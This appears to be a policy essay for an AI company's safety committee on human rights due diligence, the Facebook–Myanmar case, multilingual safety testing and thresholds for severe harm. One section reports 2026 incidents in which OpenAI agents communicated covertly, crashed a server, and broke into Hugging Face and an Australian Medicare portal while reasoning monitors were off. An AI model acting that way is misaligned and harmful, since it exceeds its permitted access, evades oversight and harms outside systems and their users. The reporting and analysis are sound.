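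The company's next step depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to harm that someone else does, it should end its own part and use its *leverage* (its ability to change the other party's behaviour) to reduce the rest. The hardest case is when the company doesn't contribute to the harm, but the harm is "directly linked" to its products through a customer or supplier. It should then weigh how much leverage it has, how severe the harm is and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

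The company should then track whether its response works, partly by asking those affected, and report enough for outsiders to judge the response. People need a way to complain that they know about, trust and can use. If the company caused or contributed to the harm, it has a duty to help provide a remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. A company that is merely linked to the harm may help the victims but does not have to, so being classed as "linked" rather than as having "contributed" can save it a lot of money.

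This method differs from the cost-benefit sums of the previous section because, under the United Nations principles, good works do not offset a failure to respect rights. A company cannot justify the persecution of someone in Myanmar by pointing to a patient cured in Brazil. The method is also better at finding grave wrongs than ordinary losses. An assessor would quickly notice a model that helped the police track dissidents, but might overlook the call-centre workers in Manila, because losing a job to a cheaper competitor is not usually a rights violation.

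### What AI companies should do, and what they publish

In February 2026, the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which adapts these steps to AI. The guidance addresses a problem for frontier developers, which is that thousands of businesses may build on one general-purpose model, too many for its developer to investigate. The developer can instead screen every new system or sale with a short questionnaire and look harder wherever the answers suggest danger, for instance because the buyer is a police force or works in a conflict zone.

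A committee could copy several of the OECD's suggestions directly into its rules. The company can set up a dedicated committee with independent outside experts, publish its policies in the languages of the places where it operates, and release a system gradually as evidence comes in. If severe harm is happening or imminent, the company should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. It should also consider staying out of countries where it cannot respect human rights.

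The guidance also clarifies the difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. In one scenario, a company designs software that monitors workers for signs of discontent and sells it to a firm with a record of illegal union-busting, which uses it to sack organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to hurt people and the buyer's record was known. If a university buys the same software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its staff, the seller has not contributed. A link can become a contribution over time if the company continues the relationship and does nothing about the harm.

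All of this is voluntary. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, found the guidance useful but regretted that the final text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, was much harsher, arguing that such frameworks give big technology companies "plausible deniability".

The older, larger frontier developers have done most of the formal human rights work. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all published human rights policies, and in 2019 Google released a summary of an outside assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities' faces. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their new models, but they organise their safety policies around dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, rather than people's rights. No frontier developer appears to have published a full human rights impact assessment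 of a frontier model before releasing it.

Other evidence suggests that organisations are generally weak at the first step, identifying harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reviews the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and finds that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public.

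### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-documented case of a technology company failing to find out what its product was doing abroad. In 2012 only 1.1% of people there used the internet. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users in the country, about a third of the population, according to the Reuters report *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018). For many of them Facebook was the internet, but the company had no office or staff there.

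Buddhist nationalists and the army used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson. About 700,000 Rohingya fled, most of them to camps in Bangladesh. UN investigators later said 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate.

Civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. Reuters found that activists had described numerous problems with the system for reporting posts in a private Facebook group they shared with researchers and company employees. But hardly anyone at the company could read what users were reporting. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese, and it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar that year.

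Facebook's automated systems did not fill the gap, because they often missed slurs. Most people in Myanmar typed with a font called Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard, and a company official admitted to Reuters that the systems had difficulty interpreting the script. In April 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised US senators that the company would hire dozens more Burmese speakers. That August, Reuters reported that it had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. The next day the company said it had been "too slow", according to NDTV.

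The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. A year later, its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and had "substantively contributed" to the level of acrimony, Time reported. On August 27, 2018, the mission called for Myanmar's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide. It also described Facebook's response to online hatred as "slow and ineffective", but conceded that matters had improved in recent months, according to Silicon Republic. Facebook banned 20 military figures and organisations the same day.

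The United Nations' *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) includes a small experiment that any committee could copy. The investigators reported a Facebook post that described a human rights defender as a traitor and drew calls for his death. They reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar did not determine how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent study. Soldiers burned the villages, and hatred of the Rohingya long predates the internet. But the evidence shows that Facebook did not examine how its platform was being used in Myanmar, despite years of warnings and enough money to hire translators.

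Before the mission published these findings, Facebook had commissioned an assessment from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice between May and September 2018 and consulted about 60 people, including activists, officials and start-ups. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR had the final say over the text. BSR's priorities included harm to physical security, above all incitement to violence, because many people were at risk, they could be killed, and deleting a post afterwards could not undo a death.

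The interviews revealed concerns that would have been hard to learn about from California. Most local groups worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much, which is a common concern in the United States. They thought Facebook's rules were mostly fine but poorly enforced. Some felt that the company had in effect outsourced the work of finding bad posts to them without giving them the resources to do it. One interviewee said, "We are not in the delete-Facebook camp", and the groups valued Facebook because it had given people a way to criticise the government and organise peaceful protests.

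BSR's most debatable judgment was that Facebook neither caused nor contributed to these harms and was only "directly linked" to them through its users. On that reading, Facebook owed the Rohingya no remedy. But Facebook also ranked the posts that each person saw, and it kept doing so for years after the first warnings. Under the test that the OECD later applied to AI, a company that is linked to a harm contributes to it by failing to act. By that test, BSR was probably too lenient. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking system had actively amplified hatred and that the company owed the Rohingya a remedy. When young refugees asked Facebook for $1 million for education in the camps, it declined, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

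In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook accepted that it had not been doing enough before 2018, and it did change a lot. By November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, about one for every 200,000 users. It stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users. In 2020 it began giving UN investigators data it had preserved, and in 2021 it adopted the human rights policy BSR had recommended.

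Facebook's favourite measure of progress is the share of hate speech that it finds before any user complains, which rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. The 63% is a share of the roughly 64,000 items on which Facebook acted, so it would have been the same even if half of all hateful posts had escaped both the company and its users.

Later evidence suggests that a lot of hate speech did get through. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all of them (the group withdrew them before they ran). In 2024, UN investigators reported hate speech on 30 of 37 Facebook pages with no outward tie to the army but which often shared creators and editors with army pages (The Star, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024). Human Rights Myanmar's *A year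 of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with actionable hate speech over a year on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. None of these figures shows what share of hateful posts still gets through, but hiring 99 people clearly did not solve the problem.

### How far the lesson carries over

A frontier developer today is in some ways like Facebook in 2014. Its product spreads to countries where it has no staff, and people use it in languages that few of its employees read. The people who notice a problem first have no easy way to reach anyone with authority.

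AI developers have an easier task than Facebook did, because they can put thousands of Burmese questions to a model before release and read the answers. Nobody could have tested Facebook in advance for what Burmese nationalists would post on it. A model also has a release date, at which a committee can ask what the company has checked, while Facebook's growth in Myanmar had no such point. Today's models can also read and translate Burmese, so finding problems in that language costs far less than it did.

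Studying a model's use is also harder than studying hateful posts, which Reuters could count because they were public. Conversations with a model are private, so outsiders mostly see the results, such as a scam message or a wrong diagnosis, and may never learn that a model produced them. The developer can study conversations on its own servers, as far as its privacy promises allow, but not conversations with copies that people have downloaded.

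Developers are also closer to the harm than Facebook was. If a chatbot tells someone in Mandalay to take a lethal dose, no other user wrote the advice, so "directly linked" would understate the company's role. A developer would therefore have a weaker case than Facebook had for using BSR's reasoning to avoid paying for a remedy.

### Where people use the models

The easiest place to start is data on use by country, which developers already have. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6% of conversations with Claude, and India came second with 7.2%. But India's use was only about a quarter of what would be expected from its share of the world's working-age population, while Israel's was about seven times what would be expected from its own share. Coding made up over half of use in India and about a third worldwide.

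In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI of any brand in the second half of 2025. It was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. The share was about 25% across richer countries and about 14% across poorer ones. Because far more people live in the poorer countries, 14% still comes to several hundred million users.

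A committee would do better to rank countries by both the number of users and the severity of what could go wrong, and then add places that don't appear in usage figures but run vulnerable software or face a conflict. Ranking by number of users alone would neglect small countries where a failure could be grave, such as Myanmar in 2014. It would also miss those affected without using the model, such as a hospital patient whose records a criminal has locked or a water utility waiting for a repair.

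### Testing in languages other than English

Most safety research focuses on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages such as Mandarin received little attention compared with English.

The most relevant official test is a joint exercise by government AI institutes and partners from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025),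 finds that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and by type of harm.

In the same exercise, an AI model graded the answers and people checked its grades, which were more reliable in some languages than in others. A company that relies on an AI grader to save money may therefore miss the failures it is looking for in a language such as Telugu. Literal translation also causes problems, since a question about a crime or an insult may make little sense in a country where people commit the crime differently or use other insults.

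Safety gaps appear even between languages with plenty of training data. For *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich and colleagues tested a range of models with 75,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Meta's Llama 3.2 often gave unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian but stayed safe in the other four languages. An average over all topics, or a spot check in French, would not have revealed this.

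In *Don't Trust the Salt* (2026), Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, describes more than 600 comparisons of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the sort of questions refugees ask, in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. The answers were worst in Kurdish and Pashto. Gemini declined to recommend herbal remedies for serious symptoms when asked in English, but suggested some when asked in other languages.

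All these models are well behind today's best, and newer ones are better at most languages. By early 2026 Anthropic was running its standard tests of harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and reporting only small differences between them. So the gap may have nearly closed for openly harmful requests in widely used languages. But these results give little reassurance about languages such as Burmese or Pashto, or about subtler failures such as the herbal remedies.

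The size of a test also matters. Suppose testers put 100 risky questions to a model in Burmese and see no bad answers. If the true failure rate were 3%, they would still have about a 5% chance of getting this result (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the test only rules out failure rates above roughly 3%. If people in Myanmar ask a million such questions a year, up to 30,000 bad answers would be consistent with that result. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 questions, which is still inexpensive.

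### When the company noticed, and whom it told

Some effects appear only after something has gone wrong, so a committee also depends on how quickly the company notices and whom it tells. Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 are discouraging in both respects.

The first is the intrusion into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain has pieced together the dates. From May 12, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using an internal message board. A team at the company noticed agents communicating in May but did not see what it meant. On June 27, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

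The agents then broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI recognised them as its own about a week later, and only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police. OpenAI told the public on July 21. It had not been running its usual tools for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the harm itself, much as activists in Myanmar had done, though it had the advantage of being a technology company with its own security staff.

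In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November report in the magazine Information Age, quotes the prime minister, who considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, Australian officials could not check for themselves what the agent had reached or decide whether to warn patients.

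The law does little to help foreign governments find out when a model has entered a system in their country. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but to the state's own emergency office. A committee could require that, once staff have good reason to think a model has entered someone else's system, they tell the system's owner, the owner's government and the committee within a fixed number of days. Staff should not wait until the company understands the cause, because the owner may be able to limit the damage sooner.

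### Commissioned, late and non-binding

Critics of human rights assessments have a strong case, much of it based on Facebook's assessment in Myanmar. Facebook chose the assessor, BSR, paid for the work and supplied part of the information. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the result "anodyne" and complains that it avoids the difficult questions the UN mission had raised about social media and mass atrocities. BSR started work nine months after the army's campaign began and about six years after the first warnings, and its recommendations were not binding. On this view, a committee can order such a report and cite it without having to change anything.

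Payment is probably the least serious of these problems. Companies pay their auditors too, and BSR did publish findings that embarrassed Facebook. BSR's terms of reference did more damage because they did not cover the most important questions, which were what violations had occurred in Myanmar and whether Facebook's policies worked in practice. A committee can avoid this by choosing the assessor and writing the terms itself, rather than leaving both to the managers whose product is under review. It can also promise in advance to publish the report, removing only details that would endanger people.

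Under the United Nations principles, companies should assess a product before they launch it, which Facebook did not do. This is difficult for model developers because they now release models every few months, and BSR's assessment took about five months. A committee could keep a standing assessment of each high-risk country and update it for each model, so that only the model's new abilities need fresh work before a release.

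An assessor's advice does not have to be binding if the committee that receives it can halt a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power, so it could refuse to consider any release without an assessment. A purely advisory committee could not do this, but it could ask for a written reply to each recommendation, which would at least make it awkward for managers to ignore one.

There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them disclose emissions in their annual reports. Reports under the main international scheme for advanced AI are still voluntary, and nobody verifies them. Harms from AI, such as threats written in Burmese, are much harder to count than emissions. A reporting rule for AI would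 have to require information that outsiders can check, such as the languages in which a company tested a model, the number of prompts in each, and the number of days between noticing an incident and telling the people it affected.

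## Measuring harm to very large numbers of people

Human rights due diligence ranks harms by severity but sets no threshold for how much harm is too much. To set one, a committee usually starts from a figure in a law or in its company's safety policy. These figures differ widely, and several apply only to harm from a single event.

### How laws and company policies define severe harm

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, wherever they live, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a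 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Those conditions exclude more harm than the numbers do. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on hospitals in Kenya, a human is overseeing the attack, so the deaths seem to fall outside the definition. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful American military operation overseas. California may have had to exclude this because a state has little power over federal agencies, but a company's committee doesn't have that reason to do the same.

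New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, set the limit at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's. The definition of catastrophic risk in the text published by the New York State Senate opens with the same words as California's.

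The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers more kinds of harm than the others, and it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. It is also the only one tied to a place, so a model that did grave harm in Indonesia and none in Europe would be hard to fit into it. But a company that sells the same model in both places would probably find the fault while testing for Europe.

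OpenAI gives one of its two definitions of severe harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of severe harm, "including" a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property losses from a single incident. It leaves out "serious injury", which California's law counts, so an accident that blinded 500 people and killed nobody would not meet the threshold for deaths, though the word "including" means OpenAI could still count it.

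OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still calls the foundation of its approach, sets a far higher bar. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says the high bar keeps attention on the worst risks, while its other safety work deals with lesser ones. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company still judged its Astra model by the existing thresholds.

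| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | Yes, for these figures |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No, but see below |
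| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | No |

An accident that might kill 500 people would therefore count as severe in one OpenAI document but not in the other. Members of the Safety and Security Committee need to know which definition staff used before reading that a model poses no severe risk.

### Harm without an incident

The Preparedness Framework comes close to having a single-incident rule. OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools that existed before frontier AI. The last condition means that people feel the harm at once or that nobody can feasibly put it right. A slow harm could still qualify if it were irreversible, but tests of the model would also have to measure it, and they can rarely measure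 slow harms.

Manipulation is an example. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on monitoring, its terms of service and limits on political campaigning. A year later, OpenAI included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework because the EU's code of practice for AI models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. However, OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other risks in that framework and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

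Suppose that 500 million people a year ask a model about symptoms or medicines, and that one in a million of them dies because the answer was wrong. That is 500 deaths a year, ten times California's figure. Spread evenly over 100 countries, it is five deaths in each, in different homes on different days. About 60 million people die in the world every year, so the extra deaths would raise the total by less than 0.001%, and no country's statistics would show them. The model's answers might well save more people than they killed, and those saved lives would be just as hard to detect.

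Financial losses can also go uncounted. If fraudsters used a model to take $20 each from 100 million people, the total would be $2 billion, but few victims would report it to the police. The lost wages of call-centre workers in Manila wouldn't count under California's law, however large, because lost wages are not damage to property.

There are decent reasons to single out large incidents. A disaster that kills thousands in a week can overwhelm hospitals and governments. When harm is slow, a company that notices it can change the model before most of the damage is done. An incident also gives a law something definite to apply to. Other laws already deal with bad medical advice and unfair dismissal, at least in countries that enforce them.

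But a company can only correct a slow harm if somebody measures it. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give three reasons why few people do. First, a gradual change in millions of users is less vivid than a catastrophe and has no single event to identify. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since someone who grows lonelier while talking to a chatbot may be talking to it because they are lonely. Third, measuring the harm requires following people over months instead of grading single answers. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, while the replies together make the user more suspicious. They present this as a scenario to investigate and don't claim to have shown that it happens. Still, Facebook's role in the violence in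 Myanmar built up over years of posts, and hardly any single post would have met a 50-death test.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise company frameworks for leaving out long-term effects such as large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. They widened their own first draft, which covered only dangerous abilities, after workshops with outside experts. But such effects are harder to measure than to add to a framework. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate a risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the chance that the chain runs to its end and by the damage if it does. They have tested this method mainly on cyberattacks and don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

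For some of these harms, a committee can make a cruder estimate by multiplying the rate of serious failures by the number of uses. The rate has to come from the company's own records, because national statistics are too coarse. To rule out a rate of dangerously wrong answers above one in a million, reviewers would need to check about three million randomly chosen health conversations and find no such answers. People can't read that many, but a model can do the first pass and send doubtful cases to doctors. This method works for wrong doses but would do little for loneliness or lost trust, where nobody can mark a single answer as the failure.

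In the medical example, the harm to each user looks small only because it is a small chance of dying, and 500 people die. Some philosophers doubt that small harms add up at all. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that sparing millions of people a trivial annoyance can't justify leaving one person in agony. That may be right about annoyances, but it doesn't apply to the medical example.

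### Stating how much risk is acceptable

The definitions so far describe how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, but not how likely it may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, in terms of both likelihood and severity. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

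AI companies have mostly avoided stating such limits. In early 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer had set one explicitly. Every developer still accepts some level of risk when it decides which safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't tell what that level is. Campos and colleagues suggest starting with limits such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, and think regulators should ideally choose the figure through a democratic process.

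The main attraction of a risk threshold is that it is defined by harm to people, for which a model's capabilities are only a proxy. A model may be able to design a toxin, but the danger also depends on who can use it and how well prepared the world is. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a committee compare the danger from cyberattacks with the danger from biological weapons and spend its safety budget accordingly, though Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow the comparison. A threshold adds a duty to act on the estimates, and a company that sets one in advance can't wait to see the result before deciding how much risk is acceptable. It also leaves engineers free to choose whichever safeguards work best.

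The strongest objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't fully understand why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who wants to misuse them. Companies subject to a limit also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to break a biological attack into steps, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and give each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the total. Critics add that AI developers, like the makers of electricity, cannot foresee or prevent every use of their product. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a reason to specify which effects count. Any limit also requires a judgment about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be, but companies already make that judgment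 each time they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems right while risk estimates are so poor. But capability thresholds also leave much to discretion. OpenAI, for example, restarted Astra's training without written safeguards for a critical model. If the company had stated a limit on risk, someone would at least have had to argue that the restart stayed within it.

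Whoever writes a threshold also has to decide which harms count, based on where they occur and how they arise. American nuclear rules cover individuals within one mile of a plant and populations within 50 miles. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that the area may need to be unrestricted, because a cyberattack can hit any connected system in the world. They also describe a possible rule that would count only direct effects. It would include victims of criminals who misuse a model, such as patients at a hacked hospital in Kenya, but exclude workers whom AI displaces, such as call-centre staff in Manila. A committee that adopts this rule should say openly whom it excludes, so that somebody else can take responsibility for them.

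### One in a million, for eight billion people

Many regulators limit each person's risk of death from a given source to one in a million per year. That is strict for a factory. If 50,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces exactly that risk, the plant will kill one of them every 20 years on average.

Apply the limit to everyone alive, and the result is very different:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

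A model could meet the standard individual limit in every country and still cause a death toll each year that counts as severe harm under OpenAI's highest bar. To hold the world total to the chemical plant's one death every 20 years, the individual limit would have to be about six in a trillion. (Several companies could also each stay within a limit that their combined risk exceeds.)

Neither limit is obviously right. A one-in-a-million risk to a person in Malawi is no greater because billions of others face it too, and she may think it well worth taking if the model helps her. The total matters more to whoever imposes the risk. A company that expects 8,000 deaths a year should be willing to spend far more on preventing them than one that expects a death every 20 years, but someone who considers only the risk to each individual will treat both companies alike.

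Individual risk also doesn't show whether people would die separately or all at once. One model might cause 8,000 separate deaths every year, while another causes none in a normal year but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. Most people would still regard these as very different dangers, which is why regulators often set an additional limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

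### The F-N curve

The usual tool for this is the *F-N curve*. F is the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. An analyst works out F for 10 deaths, 100, 1,000 and so on, and plots the results. The curve never rises as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the activity passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

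Regulators disagree about how much risk of a mass-casualty accident is acceptable. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A likelihood of one in 10 million would be acceptable under a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, but 100 times too high under a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels. These two standards probably differ partly because they govern different things. Even so, a committee can find a figure from a respectable regulator to support almost any decision.

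Jonkman, van Gelder and Vrijling, in "An Overview of Quantitative Risk Measures for Loss of Life and Economic Damage" (2003), write the limit lines of several countries in one form, F ≤ C/N^α. The constant C sets how strict the line is overall, and the exponent α sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get bigger. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites uses α = 2, so the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer:

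F ≤ 0.001/N² per year, for accidents with 10 or more deaths

The Dutch apply it to each site separately and treat it as a guide value, so an authority may allow a site to exceed it for stated reasons. Nobody designed it for a product that reaches the whole world, but extending it to one shows what such rules imply.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, 0.001/N² | The same without the square, 0.001/N |
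|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in a billion years | Once in a million years |
| 1,000,000 or more | Once in 10^15 years | Once in a billion years |

The Dutch limit for a million deaths is once in a quadrillion years, or about 70,000 times the age of the universe. No test of a model could show that its developer had met this limit. "Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) explains why a better calculation wouldn't help either. Suppose a safety argument puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a quadrillion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in 10,000, then the overall chance is at least one in a million (0.01 × 0.0001), which is a billion times the argument's estimate.

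Many experts put the risk many orders of magnitude higher anyway. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This guess is about AI as a whole, not one company's model. Spread over a century, it still comes to about one in 2,000 a year. Anyone who took both the guess and the Dutch formula seriously would have to stop building frontier models.

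The square is also hard to defend because a person who dies in an accident with 999 others loses no more than a person who dies alone. Evans and Verlander, in "What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?" (1997), showed that limit lines can lead to inconsistent decisions. A site whose curve runs just below the Dutch line for its whole length passes, with about 0.0002 expected deaths a year. A second site, where the only possible accident would kill 100 people and happens once in five million years, has a tenth as many expected deaths. Yet it fails, because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 10 million years.

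It makes sense to give very large accidents some extra weight. A city can keep functioning after an accident that kills ten people, but one that kills a million would probably destroy the hospitals, supply chains and government that the survivors need. An accident that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. These effects don't justify using the square in particular.

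Hong Kong's guidelines use the line without the square and stop it at 1,000 deaths, beyond which the risk in effect counts as unacceptable. This limit is practical for a gas depot, which the owner can move or make smaller, but it would amount to a ban for a frontier model, since developers already class some of their models as able to help with weapons or attacks that could kill more than 1,000 people.

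An F-N line is still useful to a committee for accidents that kill perhaps ten to several thousand people, because past epidemics, industrial disasters and attacks on infrastructure give estimators some evidence. For accidents that could kill a million, the committee would learn more by asking which safeguards would all have to fail, whether one cause could defeat them together, and who outside the company has tried to break them. It should also keep a separate total for deaths that occur one at a time, because the Dutch line starts at ten deaths per accident and would leave out the 8,000 scattered deaths in the earlier example.

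### Why large numbers fail to register

Even a committee with good figures may not respond to them in proportion. *Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to place about the same value on preventing a harm whether it affects a few individuals or very many. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked more than 1,000 shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl drown. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

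The study has weaknesses. Exxon paid for the research programme after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it stood to gain from evidence that such surveys are unreliable. The questionnaires also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, which may have made all three numbers seem small. In 1997 Richard Carson, a leading defender of these surveys, listed more than 30 studies in which people offered more money for larger benefits. But a study could meet that standard even if people offered only slightly more for a benefit a hundred times larger.

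It also isn't irrational for a shopper to offer $80 in both cases, since she has a limited budget and may see the payment as her fair share of a good cause. When Schkade and Payne (1994) had 105 adults think aloud while answering a similar question about waterfowl, many reasoned this way, and the number of birds again made no significant difference to what they offered. A committee member has less excuse for giving the same answer in both cases, because the money isn't theirs and the question is how much harm the company may cause.

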